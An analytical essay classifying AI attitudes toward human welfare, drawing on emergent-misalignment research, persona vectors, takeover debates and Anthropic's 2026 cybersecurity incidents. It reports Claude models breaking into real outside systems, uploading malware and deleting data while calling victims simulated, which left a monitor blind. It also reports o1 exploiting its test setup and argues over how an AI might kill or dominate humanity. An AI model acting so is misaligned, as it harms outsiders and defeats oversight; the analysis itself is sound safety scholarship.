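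Pistono and Yampolskiy list who might try to build a malevolent AI, including militaries, governments, corporations, criminals, doomsday cults and people who want to commit suicide by AI. Few of them want harm for its own sake. An army that builds robot soldiers wants to win, and a robot that kills on command may give human welfare no weight. A doomsday cult, however, wants the deaths and might build a system that wants them too. Althaus points out that harm can also appeal to people who are not sadists, since fanatics may believe that inflicting extreme suffering on wrongdoers is morally good. A system with their values would give negative weight to the welfare of anyone it considered a wrongdoer, which might be most of humanity.

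Pistono and Yampolskiy also describe how careless designers with no ill intent could produce what they call a malevolent AI. Their examples include connecting an untested system to the internet, giving it goals without checking them for side effects, and putting it in charge of power plants. These steps would make an indifferent system more dangerous without making it hate anyone. Someone who wanted a hateful system would face the same difficulty as well-meaning developers, because nobody can reliably give a system the final goal they have in mind. A crude version may be much easier, however. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) warns that bad actors can easily misalign a model broadly by fine-tuning it (training it further) on a narrow set of bad examples.

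### A reversed sign

A system could also become malicious by accident if a programming error reversed its objective. Yampolskiy imagines a hacker flipping a sign so that a system meant to cure cancer tries to maximise the number of cases.

A real sign error occurred in 2019, when OpenAI researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books cheerfully. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) explains the method. People picked the most positive and happy of four continuations, and a second model, called a reward model, learned to predict their choices. The researchers then trained GPT-2 to produce text with a high predicted reward r, with a penalty for straying too far from natural language. Let ρ be the probability that the original model gives to a continuation, and let β be the strength of the penalty. The ideal trained model gives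 each continuation a probability proportional to

ρ × e^(r/β)

so it favours text that is both natural and highly rated.

A change to the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. Together, these changes replaced r with −r in the formula, so the model still wrote natural language but was trained to get the lowest possible ratings. Raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the model soon wrote nothing else, no matter how innocent the opening passage was. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed the bug only after training had finished.

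The GPT-2 error shows that a single mistake can reverse an objective without making the system incompetent. It did not create malice toward people, because the model's objective concerned ratings of text. A system given a reversed proxy for welfare seeks the opposite of that proxy, so how much harm it does depends on the proxy. Obscene fiction harms few people, but the system in Yampolskiy's example would seek people's illness, which is itself a harm, as an end.

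In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) deliberately reversed a modern reward model's preferences by fine-tuning it on 1,000 pairs of answers, all about medicine or all about finance, with the harmful answer in each pair marked as better. In tests on eight fields of advice, the original model never preferred the harmful answer. After fine-tuning, it did so in 86% to 97% of cases in the seven fields the training had not covered. A control model that learned to prefer politer medical advice chose the harmful answer in only 9.5% of cases. The damaged models lost only about 5 points on a standard test of reward models, so someone who downloaded one might not notice anything wrong.

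The reversal was much weaker on open-ended questions. The model trained on harmful medical advice preferred the harmful answer 69% of the time when asked about a husband, but only 1% of the time when asked about being ruler of the world. For the model trained on harmful financial advice, the figures were 90% and 18%. The models had learned a broad preference for bad advice, which differs from a wish to see humanity suffer.

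### Learning cruelty from people

Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of cruelty. They can also start to behave cruelly after training on something that seems unrelated, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then told users to electrocute themselves and advocated wiping out humanity.

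Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley's team trained the model in the original experiment on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. When the team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the purpose implied by the training data seemed to matter more than the code itself.

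To explain this, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and that further training refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. If the user asks for insecure code, writing it shows only obedience, and the training no longer has this effect. On this account, a model can come to express hatred although nobody trained it to, which weakens the argument that malice is unlikely because developers don't aim at it.

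Emergent misalignment can make a model much more deceptive without making it much more hostile to people. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. A score of 0 means fine-tuning changed nothing, and 1 means it made the behaviour as frequent as possible. Deception rose the most in nine of the 13 datasets. In Gemma-4-31B, a recent Google model, deception scored 0.425 and anti-human sentiment only 0.066. However, deception was already common before fine-tuning, which makes its scores harder to compare with the others.

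The two newest models in the study changed least overall. Qwen3.8-27B, from Alibaba, hardly changed, but Domingues and colleagues suspect their fine-tuning method reached less of this model because of its unusual architecture. It is too early to conclude that newer models are immune.

Other follow-ups give reasons to distrust the exact rates. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different AI judges and slightly different rules, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd data, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, so some apparent emergent malice may just be an effect of unusual training. Nadaf could not reproduce the contrast between insecure and educational code in the written answers of a 14-billion-parameter model.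 The insecure versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational versions 4.5% to 8.0%.

Another line of research looks for malice inside the model. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to find one. Researchers prompt a model to act out a trait, such as evil, and then prompt it to act out the opposite. They average the model's internal activity over each set of responses, and the persona vector is the difference between the averages:

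v = h⁺ − h⁻

Adding a multiple of v to the model's activity as it writes strengthens the trait. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) recounts that Chen and colleagues also found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along such a vector and how much of the trait the model then expresses. They proposed using the vectors to flag suspicious training data before training.

The "evil" trait in this research comes close to malice in the strict sense. *Steering at the Source* (2026), another study of persona vectors, defines it in terms of entities that "derive satisfaction from human pain". Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors form within the first 0.22% of the initial training of OLMo-3, an open model. An evil vector from that stage could still make the finished model behave more cruelly, although later training on human preferences weakened its effect. Models therefore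 learn what malice looks like long before anyone trains them to be assistants. This is expected, since they have to predict what villains in stories will do, and it is not evidence that they want anyone to suffer.

Nadaf tested whether such a structure causes emergent misalignment. He found a small set of directions that distinguished reckless from cautious speakers and blocked them throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. But blocking the recklessness directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Adding them to a model without this fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Because the directions represent recklessness, broad misalignment may have more to do with not caring about harm than with wanting it.

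### Selection in conflict

Competition could favour hostile systems even if nobody wanted them. Macé and colleagues worry about this because a system with hostile final goals might deliberately create suffering, which could be worse than extinction. They describe four ways training might select for spite, which they define broadly.

The simplest way malice could arise is that hurting others sometimes earns a high score. Suppose developers train several agents together and keep whichever does best. An agent can come first by raising its own score or by lowering everyone else's, so a taste for harming the others would help it get selected. During training, it would behave much like an ordinary rival. The difference would appear only when harming others no longer helped it win.

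Spite can also work as a commitment. If others believe an agent will accept heavy losses to hurt anyone who defies it, they are more likely to give in to its demands. The threat is credible if the agent really wants to hurt them. Agents may also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate when they gain nothing from it.

Finally, a useful habit of punishment may generalise badly. Macé and colleagues give the example of agents that all cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. Since nobody betrays anyone, the punishment never happens, and training cannot correct its excessive harshness.

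These mechanisms are more likely to produce rivalry and revenge than malice toward humanity. The victims in training are usually other agents, and the system harms them because doing so is useful or because of something they did. To become malicious toward humanity, it would have to extend its hostility from competitors to people in general, and from particular circumstances to all circumstances. Human vengefulness is some reason to think this could happen, since people often take revenge even when it is unlikely to deter anyone.

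Macé and colleagues propose judging agents on their own performance instead of their rank, using fewer zero-sum games in training, and filtering out spiteful examples. They are not confident that these measures would work on a system that ends up misaligned anyway, because nobody knows how far motives formed early in training shape its final goals. They also acknowledge that an AI known for being less spiteful might get worse deals from its competitors, though they expect this to be a small effect.

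### Does a model that plays a villain have malice?

Most of the evidence for malice in language models is text they have written, and a model can write a villain's lines to portray a character, as a novelist does. Marks and colleagues distinguish the language model from the characters it simulates. On one view they discuss, the model is like a simulation engine with no aims of its own, and any malice belongs to the character. Their evidence includes a test in which researchers made Claude Opus 4 begin its reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal. The model then wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Nothing in its training would plausibly have given it that goal, but the goal is common in writing about dangerous AI.

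A role can still matter if it determines what the system does. On the preference reading of attitude, it makes no difference whether a system's willingness to hurt people began as an imitation of a fictional villain. A model that played that role with every user and on every task would count as malicious for the purpose of classifying harm.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that playing a role can change more than a model's wording. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and found a direction in its internal activity that predicted its choices. Under the default Assistant persona, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower on this direction than matched benign ones. When the model was prompted to be evil, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher. A comparison system that could read only the conversation's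 text showed no such reversal. Strengthening the direction for one task and weakening it for the other could raise the model's chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%.

So the evil persona seems to evaluate options using some of the same mechanisms as the Assistant, which counts against the idea that its villainy is superficial. But the hostility in this experiment came from a prompt, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single underlying agent whose preferences persist through every persona. The experiment therefore shows how the model behaves under an evil prompt, but little about what it would do without one.

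The first thing to check is whether the harmful behavior persists across situations. A malicious model would be expected to harm people even when nobody has told it to be evil and the situation doesn't resemble its training or a familiar story. Passing a few ordinary tests would not be enough to rule out malice. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which models given common remedies for emergent misalignment appeared aligned on generic tests but were still misaligned on prompts resembling the original training data.

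How much a model will sacrifice to cause harm also matters. Most studies of emergent misalignment score what a model writes, and a model gives up nothing by writing that humans should die. A better test would adapt the money-burning games. The model would do a routine job in which it could make a stranger worse off, but only by doing worse at its own task. The stranger would have done nothing wrong and would not be competing with it, and the harm would be too mundane to suggest a story. Researchers could then increase the loss in task performance needed to harm the stranger until the model stopped, which would give a rough estimate of the weight it puts on the stranger's welfare. They would also need a version in which the same choice destroyed something that mattered to nobody, to rule out a general tendency to destroy things. A malicious model should still do worse at its task to harm the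 stranger, whereas a model that only plays villains should not, because nothing in the task suggests that role.

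## Indifference: human welfare counts for nothing

An indifferent system gives no weight to human welfare, so it would not give up anything to hurt or to spare a stranger. A pocket calculator is indifferent in this sense but is harmless. The best-known argument about AI risk is that the same indifference would be fatal in a very capable system.

### From indifference to extinction

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares considers what an AI "truly indifferent" to humanity would do. His argument has four premises: the system can achieve its goals better with more resources; people are made of resources and depend on other resources that the system could use; people might interfere with it; and nothing in its values counts against harming them.

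The first premise is plausible for goals with no natural stopping point. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that a system with a hundred goals would probably have at least one that more energy would always advance a little. One objection is that an AI might be easygoing and stop after using a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky replies that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

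He also cites a test of o1, an OpenAI model, in which the program it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's setup and used it to get the answer anyway. Yudkowsky concludes that training a system to solve hard problems also trains it to be tenacious. The test is good evidence about effort on an assigned task but weaker evidence of unlimited ambition, because o1's task was over once it had the answer.

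To support the second premise, Soares points to the energy stored in living things. People would die even if the system had no use for their bodies, because Earth would freeze if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. An indifferent system would take Earth's energy even if it could also mine asteroids, as long as that energy was worth more than the resources needed to get it. This is a reply to the common objection that the solar system is so big that the AI could leave Earth alone.

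Yudkowsky makes the same point by comparing sunlight to money. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. The same fraction of French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give a stranger $77 just because he can afford to.

A better objection is that people could pay for their sunlight. According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies that the principle assumes both sides continue to exist. It does not imply that trading with people is more profitable than taking their land, and when cars replaced horses, many horses were slaughtered and made into glue. Soares adds that a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange people's atoms into a better trading partner.

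Even so, the AI would only have to gain more from trade than the little it would lose by leaving people alone. One commenter on Soares's post also mentions people's value to science and the AI's uncertainty about how other powerful beings might react if it killed them. A system that gave human welfare exactly zero weight could act on any of these reasons, since they are all instrumental.

The third premise concerns interference, including the risk that people build a rival superintelligence. Soares argues that killing people looks easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent this. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that the AI would not control the deadline, so it might have to act early. They also argue that a balance of power between several AIs would not protect people, because AIs that had agreed to divide resources would not want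 to share them with newcomers.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, objects in a comment on Soares's post that a very powerful AI could contain people with very few resources. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humanity. The premise is therefore most convincing for an AI only slightly stronger than humanity, but such an AI would also take a bigger risk by attacking. In a comment on Ryan Greenblatt's post *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), one reader argues that an AI only a little smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage or a rival AI, so killing people early would make the rest of its plan more certain. Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood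 Research, answers that mass killing could provoke a stronger response, whereas an AI might be able to build up power slowly without it.

Soares's post assumes the fourth premise. It argues that an utterly indifferent AI would kill people, and leaves to other work the question of whether AIs will be indifferent. Most of the dispute is about that question.

### Is indifference the default?

The case for indifference as the default resembles the case against malice, because caring about people, like wanting to harm them, is a specific goal. Soares thinks that making a very capable AI care about people even a tiny bit after it has reflected on its values would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

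As with malice, one objection is that developers do not pick minds at random. If a model can learn cruelty from human writing, it can presumably learn some kindness from it too, and developers also reward models for treating users well. Christiano knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI won't care about humans at all, because preferences seem to form in messy ways.

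Yudkowsky traces human kindness to evolutionary and cultural accidents, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people, and thinks machine learning is very unlikely to repeat them. Christiano argues from the same list that if many separate influences made people kinder, another process that shapes minds would probably have some such influences of its own. He takes more seriously Yudkowsky's argument that developers keep training AI systems as they become more capable, whereas evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very smart. On this argument, kindness would eventually disappear if it got in the way during enough of that training.

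Exact indifference seems a reasonable default for a system that never learned about people, such as a chess program. It would be more of a coincidence if a system trained on human writing and feedback gave human welfare a weight of exactly zero. For such a system, the important question is whether the weight is positive and how large it is.

### Would a little kindness be enough?

Christiano argues that even a tiny positive weight on human welfare could save humanity, because sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources. He guesses that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. The main drawback of sparing people would be a delay in its industrial expansion while it kept Earth habitable, probably closer to a month than a year.

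A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks most societies would spend far more than that to preserve the environment, help aliens or even respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. In a later exchange with Soares, he estimated that humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of weaker creatures. He argued that people kill cows because they gain something significant from it.

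In the welfare-weight model, let c be the value the system would lose by sparing people and w the welfare they would lose if they died. Leaving aside instrumental reasons, the system spares them if aw is greater than c. When c is tiny, a very small positive weight a is enough. But a very small negative weight could also be enough to make the system kill people, even if it gained nothing else by doing so. Christiano acknowledges this, writing that tiny preferences "one way or the other" would matter more than the resources.

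In the same comment on Soares's post, Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover causes billions of deaths at about 50%, and considers three causes more likely than complete indifference. AIs fighting each other might seize resources that people need, because a few days' advantage could decide the war. A relatively weak AI might kill people, or threaten to, in order to take over. An AI might also have preferences that conflict with human survival, such as wanting to turn Earth into a giant data centre. In each case, sparing people could require the AI to give up much more than a billionth of what it values, so a tiny positive weight on human welfare might not help.

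Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he expects such an AI to replace them with an optimised imitation. Christiano replied that anyone trying to help creatures who objected to being murdered would try something else. The exchange made Soares somewhat more open to the possibility that an AI would keep people alive and warp them, which would be closer to misguided benevolence than to indifference.

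Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, doubts that concern for existing people would survive much reflection. He compares expecting it to last with a premodern person expecting future civilisations to still look after the gods in the sky and the spirits that make plants grow. People stopped thinking in those terms without becoming crueller to the gods, and Habryka suspects that an AI might likewise abandon concepts such as "existing agents" and "preferences". Christiano doubts that people would lose nearly all their kindness to existing creatures if they thought for longer.

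Others question the analogy with animals. People may spend a millionth of their resources on animals' interests, but they spend far more on meat, eggs and cheese. Such weak concern protects a creature only when harming it brings almost no benefit. Christiano's analogy therefore depends on his estimate that an AI would gain almost nothing by killing people.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that caring slightly about something is different from giving it a small share of one's resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, a billionth of the reachable universe could be a whole galaxy, and an AI that cares slightly about humans might still prefer the galaxy to the Earth.

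The strength of this objection depends on how the system values extra resources. Suppose it has resources R and sparing people uses up a fraction f of them. If its other goals are worth an amount proportional to R, the cost of sparing people is proportional to fR, so it rises as the system gets richer. If they are worth log R, the cost is

log R − log((1 − f)R) = −log(1 − f) ≈ f

however rich it becomes. A fixed, tiny a could save people in the second case but not necessarily in the first.

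Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, even if that turns out to be an enormous amount, and that he is not assuming diminishing returns. He adds that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The commenter thinks this kind of caring is common in humans but a poor description of agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for success at tasks.

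In September 2025, Greenblatt estimated that about half of all people would die if misaligned AIs took over, with a 25% chance of extinction. He thought it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. But he gave a 20% chance that small motives would not be enough, for example because the AIs were impatient, were in an industrial race, or neglected such a minor priority.

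Much of the hope that AIs would spare people does not depend on kindness. In a later comment on the post, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would value human survival enough for its own sake to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on it at roughly 35%. He put the chance that trade would give them enough incentive at 75%, provided they cared about such trade and nobody outbid the buyers. The buyers would be aliens or other distant civilisations that wanted humanity to survive. An AI that spared people for this reason could still give human welfare zero weight.

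Soares thinks that outcome is too specific to be so likely. He also expects most versions of it to involve something people would call death, such as an AI storing copies of their minds to sell to aliens. He and Greenblatt agree that people would permanently lose control of their future either way. The dispute was still open in 2026. Some participants argued that any kindness language models had picked up might not last as developers made them more goal-directed and let them learn on their own.

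### Ignorance, recklessness and the law

A system can endanger people without being strictly indifferent to them. It may care too little, fail to realise that anyone is affected, or notice a risk and go ahead anyway. To separate these cases, let p be the probability that the system assigns to causing the harm. It acts when

change in G + a × p × change in W > 0

In the famine example, paving the farms adds 5 units to G, and a famine would take 1,000 units from W.

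| Case | Weight a | Probability p | Expected gain from paving | Would certainty of famine stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact indifference | 0 | 1 | 5 | No |
| Weight too small | 0.001 | 1 | 4 | No |
| Ignorance | 0.01 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Recklessness | 0.01 | 0.4 | 1 | Yes |

The reckless system cares enough to leave the farms alone if it is sure that interfering would cause a famine, but it accepts a 40% risk of one. An indifferent system would take the same gamble, so an observer cannot tell the two apart from that decision alone. The observer has to find out what the system would do if it were certain of the harm.

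Criminal law makes similar distinctions. The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for American state law, and it has four grades of fault. A person causes a death purposely if that is their aim, and knowingly if they are practically certain it will result. They cause it recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk but weren't. Purposeful and knowing killings are murder, while reckless killing is normally manslaughter. But a reckless killing also counts as murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Firing a gun into an occupied house is a standard example.

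These grades don't correspond neatly to the attitude scheme. A paperclip system that foresaw the famine would kill knowingly whether it gave human welfare no weight or just too little. Extreme indifference in law doesn't require giving welfare no weight either. A court infers it from how great the risk was and how poor the reason for taking it, so the person who fired into the house might meet the standard and still have been horrified to learn that someone had died.

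To cover people who avoid facing the facts, the Code also counts someone as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe it is false. That exception is hard to apply to an AI that repeatedly writes that its victims are not real.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, examines what the models appeared to believe. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The instructions did not specify which systems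 were off limits.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. After its target shut down, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the test didn't work. The model then broke into an outsider's machine.

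Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covered the first three cases. It treated them mainly as operational failures because the models seemed to think their targets were part of the exercise. The September assessment revised this view, finding that the models' reasoning about whether their surroundings were real was biased and that they pursued their tasks recklessly.

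The bias was clearest in Mythos 5. The model came across real websites, protections against automated sign-ups and outside security scanners. In 72% of its actions, its reasoning treated what it found as part of a simulation, and in another 27% it did not address whether the evidence was real. Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, however, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

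Researchers also paused the record of the incident at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm. When it admitted some possibility, they asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it then claimed that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

Hostility does not fit this behaviour. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks. A model that wanted to hurt people would also have had less reason to quit, but the early Opus 4.6 kept trying to. The research model quit within four turns every time researchers re-ran it from the point where it lost its target and offered it a way to end the test without penalty.

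Indifference is harder to rule out. In one experiment, researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to its plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before, as one would expect if harm to outsiders counted for nothing.

The model behaved differently when the evidence left no doubt that the system was live. After the researchers added a line stating that the system was on the public internet, the model never carried out the upload by its original route, although it looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of runs. By the test in the table, this fits recklessness better than exact indifference.

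However, the model may have stopped because it concluded that attacking a real system would not count as completing the exercise, or because it was following rules about what it was allowed to do. Opus 4.7 was sensitive to permission. Stronger evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate at which it interacted with the company's systems, which stayed just under 70%. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the user cut it to zero. So the experiments do not show that these models value people's welfare for its own sake. "Reckless" is the safer description because it refers only to how they handled a risk, not to their final goals.

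Another result suggests that the models lost track of their limits as they worked. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it could touch, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came right before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. A fixed weight of zero would not explain this difference.

Of the legal grades, Mythos 5 is closest to recklessness, because it often acknowledged possible harm when researchers questioned it near the point where it chose its plan. It could count as acting knowingly if its talk of a simulation was insincere, but the evidence for that is weak. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, though such tools can produce false statements. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output described them as real.

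Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but assumed it had permission. Anthropic calls this reckless, but the Code's definition of negligence may fit better, because the model mostly failed to notice the risk that it was trespassing. When researchers re-ran key moments, it questioned its authorisation only 1.5% of the time. The research model did notice that its surroundings might be real. It tested them at length, wrongly concluded that they weren't real, and later stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Stopping may have been luck, since the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs from that point.

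Anthropic later built simulated exercises that the models could not solve within the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model had said that the environment was fake, or at least that the people in it were. This time it was right, so the rates are weak evidence of what these models would do to real people.

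Biased reasoning can also mislead the systems meant to catch it. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident when it could read the model's reasoning, which kept describing the victims as simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. An indifferent system could write such excuses deliberately to avoid being stopped, but Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was trying to evade oversight.

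## Misguided benevolence: caring about people in the wrong way

A system with misguided benevolence will give up some of its other goals for people's sake, but it harms them anyway. Whether a little kindness would save humanity therefore depends on the kind of kindness. Mere interest in people is not benevolence, since a collector can be fascinated by butterflies without wishing them well.

An AI that cares about people can still go wrong in at least four ways. It can have false beliefs about what helps them, pursue a proxy for welfare instead of welfare itself, have an incomplete idea of the good, or impose a sound idea of the good on people who have not agreed to it.

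### Four faults

Suppose a system runs a town's water supply and is considering an additive that may prevent a disease. It believes the additive has a 95% chance of raising the residents' welfare by 100 units and a 5% chance of lowering it by 200. It expects a gain of 85 units, so it goes ahead. If the true chances are the other way round, the residents can expect to lose 185. Nothing is wrong with the system's values, but it has a false belief about what helps. Because it is using the additive for the residents' sake, good evidence would make it stop. The ignorant factory manager who paved the farms also had a false belief, but it was not trying to help anyone.

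Evidence of that kind does not stop a system that pursues a proxy. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI does what people asked in a destructive way they did not foresee. In an example from *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of part of the book, people ask an AI to make them smile, and it manipulates their facial muscles instead of making them happy. Showing it that the people are miserable gives it no reason to change anything, because they are still smiling. Reported happiness has the same weakness as a proxy, since a system could raise the scores by threatening anyone who gave a low one. Although the word "perverse" can suggest the spite of a folk-tale genie twisting a wish, Bostrom's AI only does what its goal requires.

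An idea of the good can also be correct but incomplete. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence with almost every human value except a preference for novelty. It would find the best possible day and repeat it forever. Suppose the best day is worth 10 units to a person the first time and its value halves with each repetition, while varied good days are worth 9 units each. A thousand varied days are worth 9,000 units, but a thousand copies of the best day are worth less than 20. A system that ignores boredom would value the copies at 10,000 units and choose them.

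Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect this to happen, because engineers who could get everything right except novelty could almost surely also stop the AI from acting before they had finished. They use the example to argue that leaving out one value can do great damage once a system can get exactly what it wants without consulting anyone.

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is a classic story about care without consent. Robots arrive with a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over people's work and forbid anything risky, and when an opponent refuses to accept this, they operate on his brain. People have nothing left to do but sit with folded hands. The robots' idea of the good is also incomplete, because they put safety far above freedom.

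Acting without a person's consent can be a fault in itself. A system might have a sound idea of a good life, including freedom, and correctly predict that a woman's plan to sail round the world alone will leave her 50 units worse off, while stopping her will leave her 30 units worse off through lost control over her own life. So it sabotages her boat. Philosophers call this paternalism, which means overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. Many people would think the decision was hers even if both numbers were correct. On their view, consent is a limit on what others may do to someone, not one more good to add to the total. One could object that the system must be undervaluing freedom, which would make this another case of an incomplete idea of the good.

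### Caring a little and still ruining lives

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the hope that an AI would pick up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want" and spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on it. They think this hope is probably an illusion, because they expect the AI's other preferences to distort this one. In the welfare-weight model, the AI would then put a small weight on a distorted W′ instead of on W. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise edit people into something it liked better.

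Even without such distortion, the AI could interpret the preference in many ways:

- It might grant every wish without safeguards, until someone wished for humanity's destruction.
- It might keep people apart so that they could not kill each other, and then grant small wishes with which most of them would ruin their minds or lives.
- It might satisfy people's wishes for spite and vengeance along with their wishes for love.
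- It might govern people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or let their values change but steer the changes to suit itself.
- It might decide that all living things count almost equally as people, and build a paradise for nematodes.
- It might move human minds into a computer simulation and leave them alone, so that the first to master it became permanent dictators.

These futures have different faults. An AI that grants every wish treats requests as a proxy for people's good. It does nothing to the wisher without consent, which shows that consent does not guarantee a good result. Government by the values of the 2020s might begin with a reasonable idea of the good and then impose it on people who had outgrown it. An AI that steers people's values gets around the need for consent by producing people who agree with it. In the nematode paradise, the AI is mistaken about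 whose good counts, which is not one of the four faults.

The list shows that a slightly caring AI could ruin lives, but not that it probably would. Yudkowsky and Soares call its items examples, not predictions. An AI that learned about helping from human writing would presumably also learn many of the qualifications people attach to it, such as that granting a suicidal wish is not kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could, in principle, aim at whatever people are trying to do, so engineers would not have to list every human value and weight it correctly. But they doubt current training methods could produce an AI that reliably did this. They consider it much more important that an AI let people correct it after they discover a mistake.

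### A kind master

Even an AI with none of these faults could make people unfree, as Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). Sparrow begins with AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. He then applies the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. On this account, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, that is, without having to consider the other's interests or opinions. This is domination even if the party never interferes. A pet dog may be free to roam the house, for example, but only as long as its owner allows it.

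Sparrow considers several ways a benevolent AI might avoid dominating people. It might interfere only when that was in their interests, but a benevolent dictator does the same, and people under such a ruler are free only if they can contest its decisions. It might instead ask people what they want and then do it. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but notes that citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that stops listening, whereas writers on superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow a superintelligent AI. Finally, the AI's makers might guarantee that it would never want to act against people. It would still have the power to do so, and making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of people's interests.

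Domination in this sense does not depend on the welfare weight, on W′ or on the system's beliefs. A kind superintelligence and a cruel one with the same powers would both dominate humanity, so the attitude scheme cannot capture Sparrow's complaint. Sparrow criticises the rival view that people are free as long as nobody actually stops them from doing what they want, but that view has the advantage of explaining why people would be freer under the kind machine.

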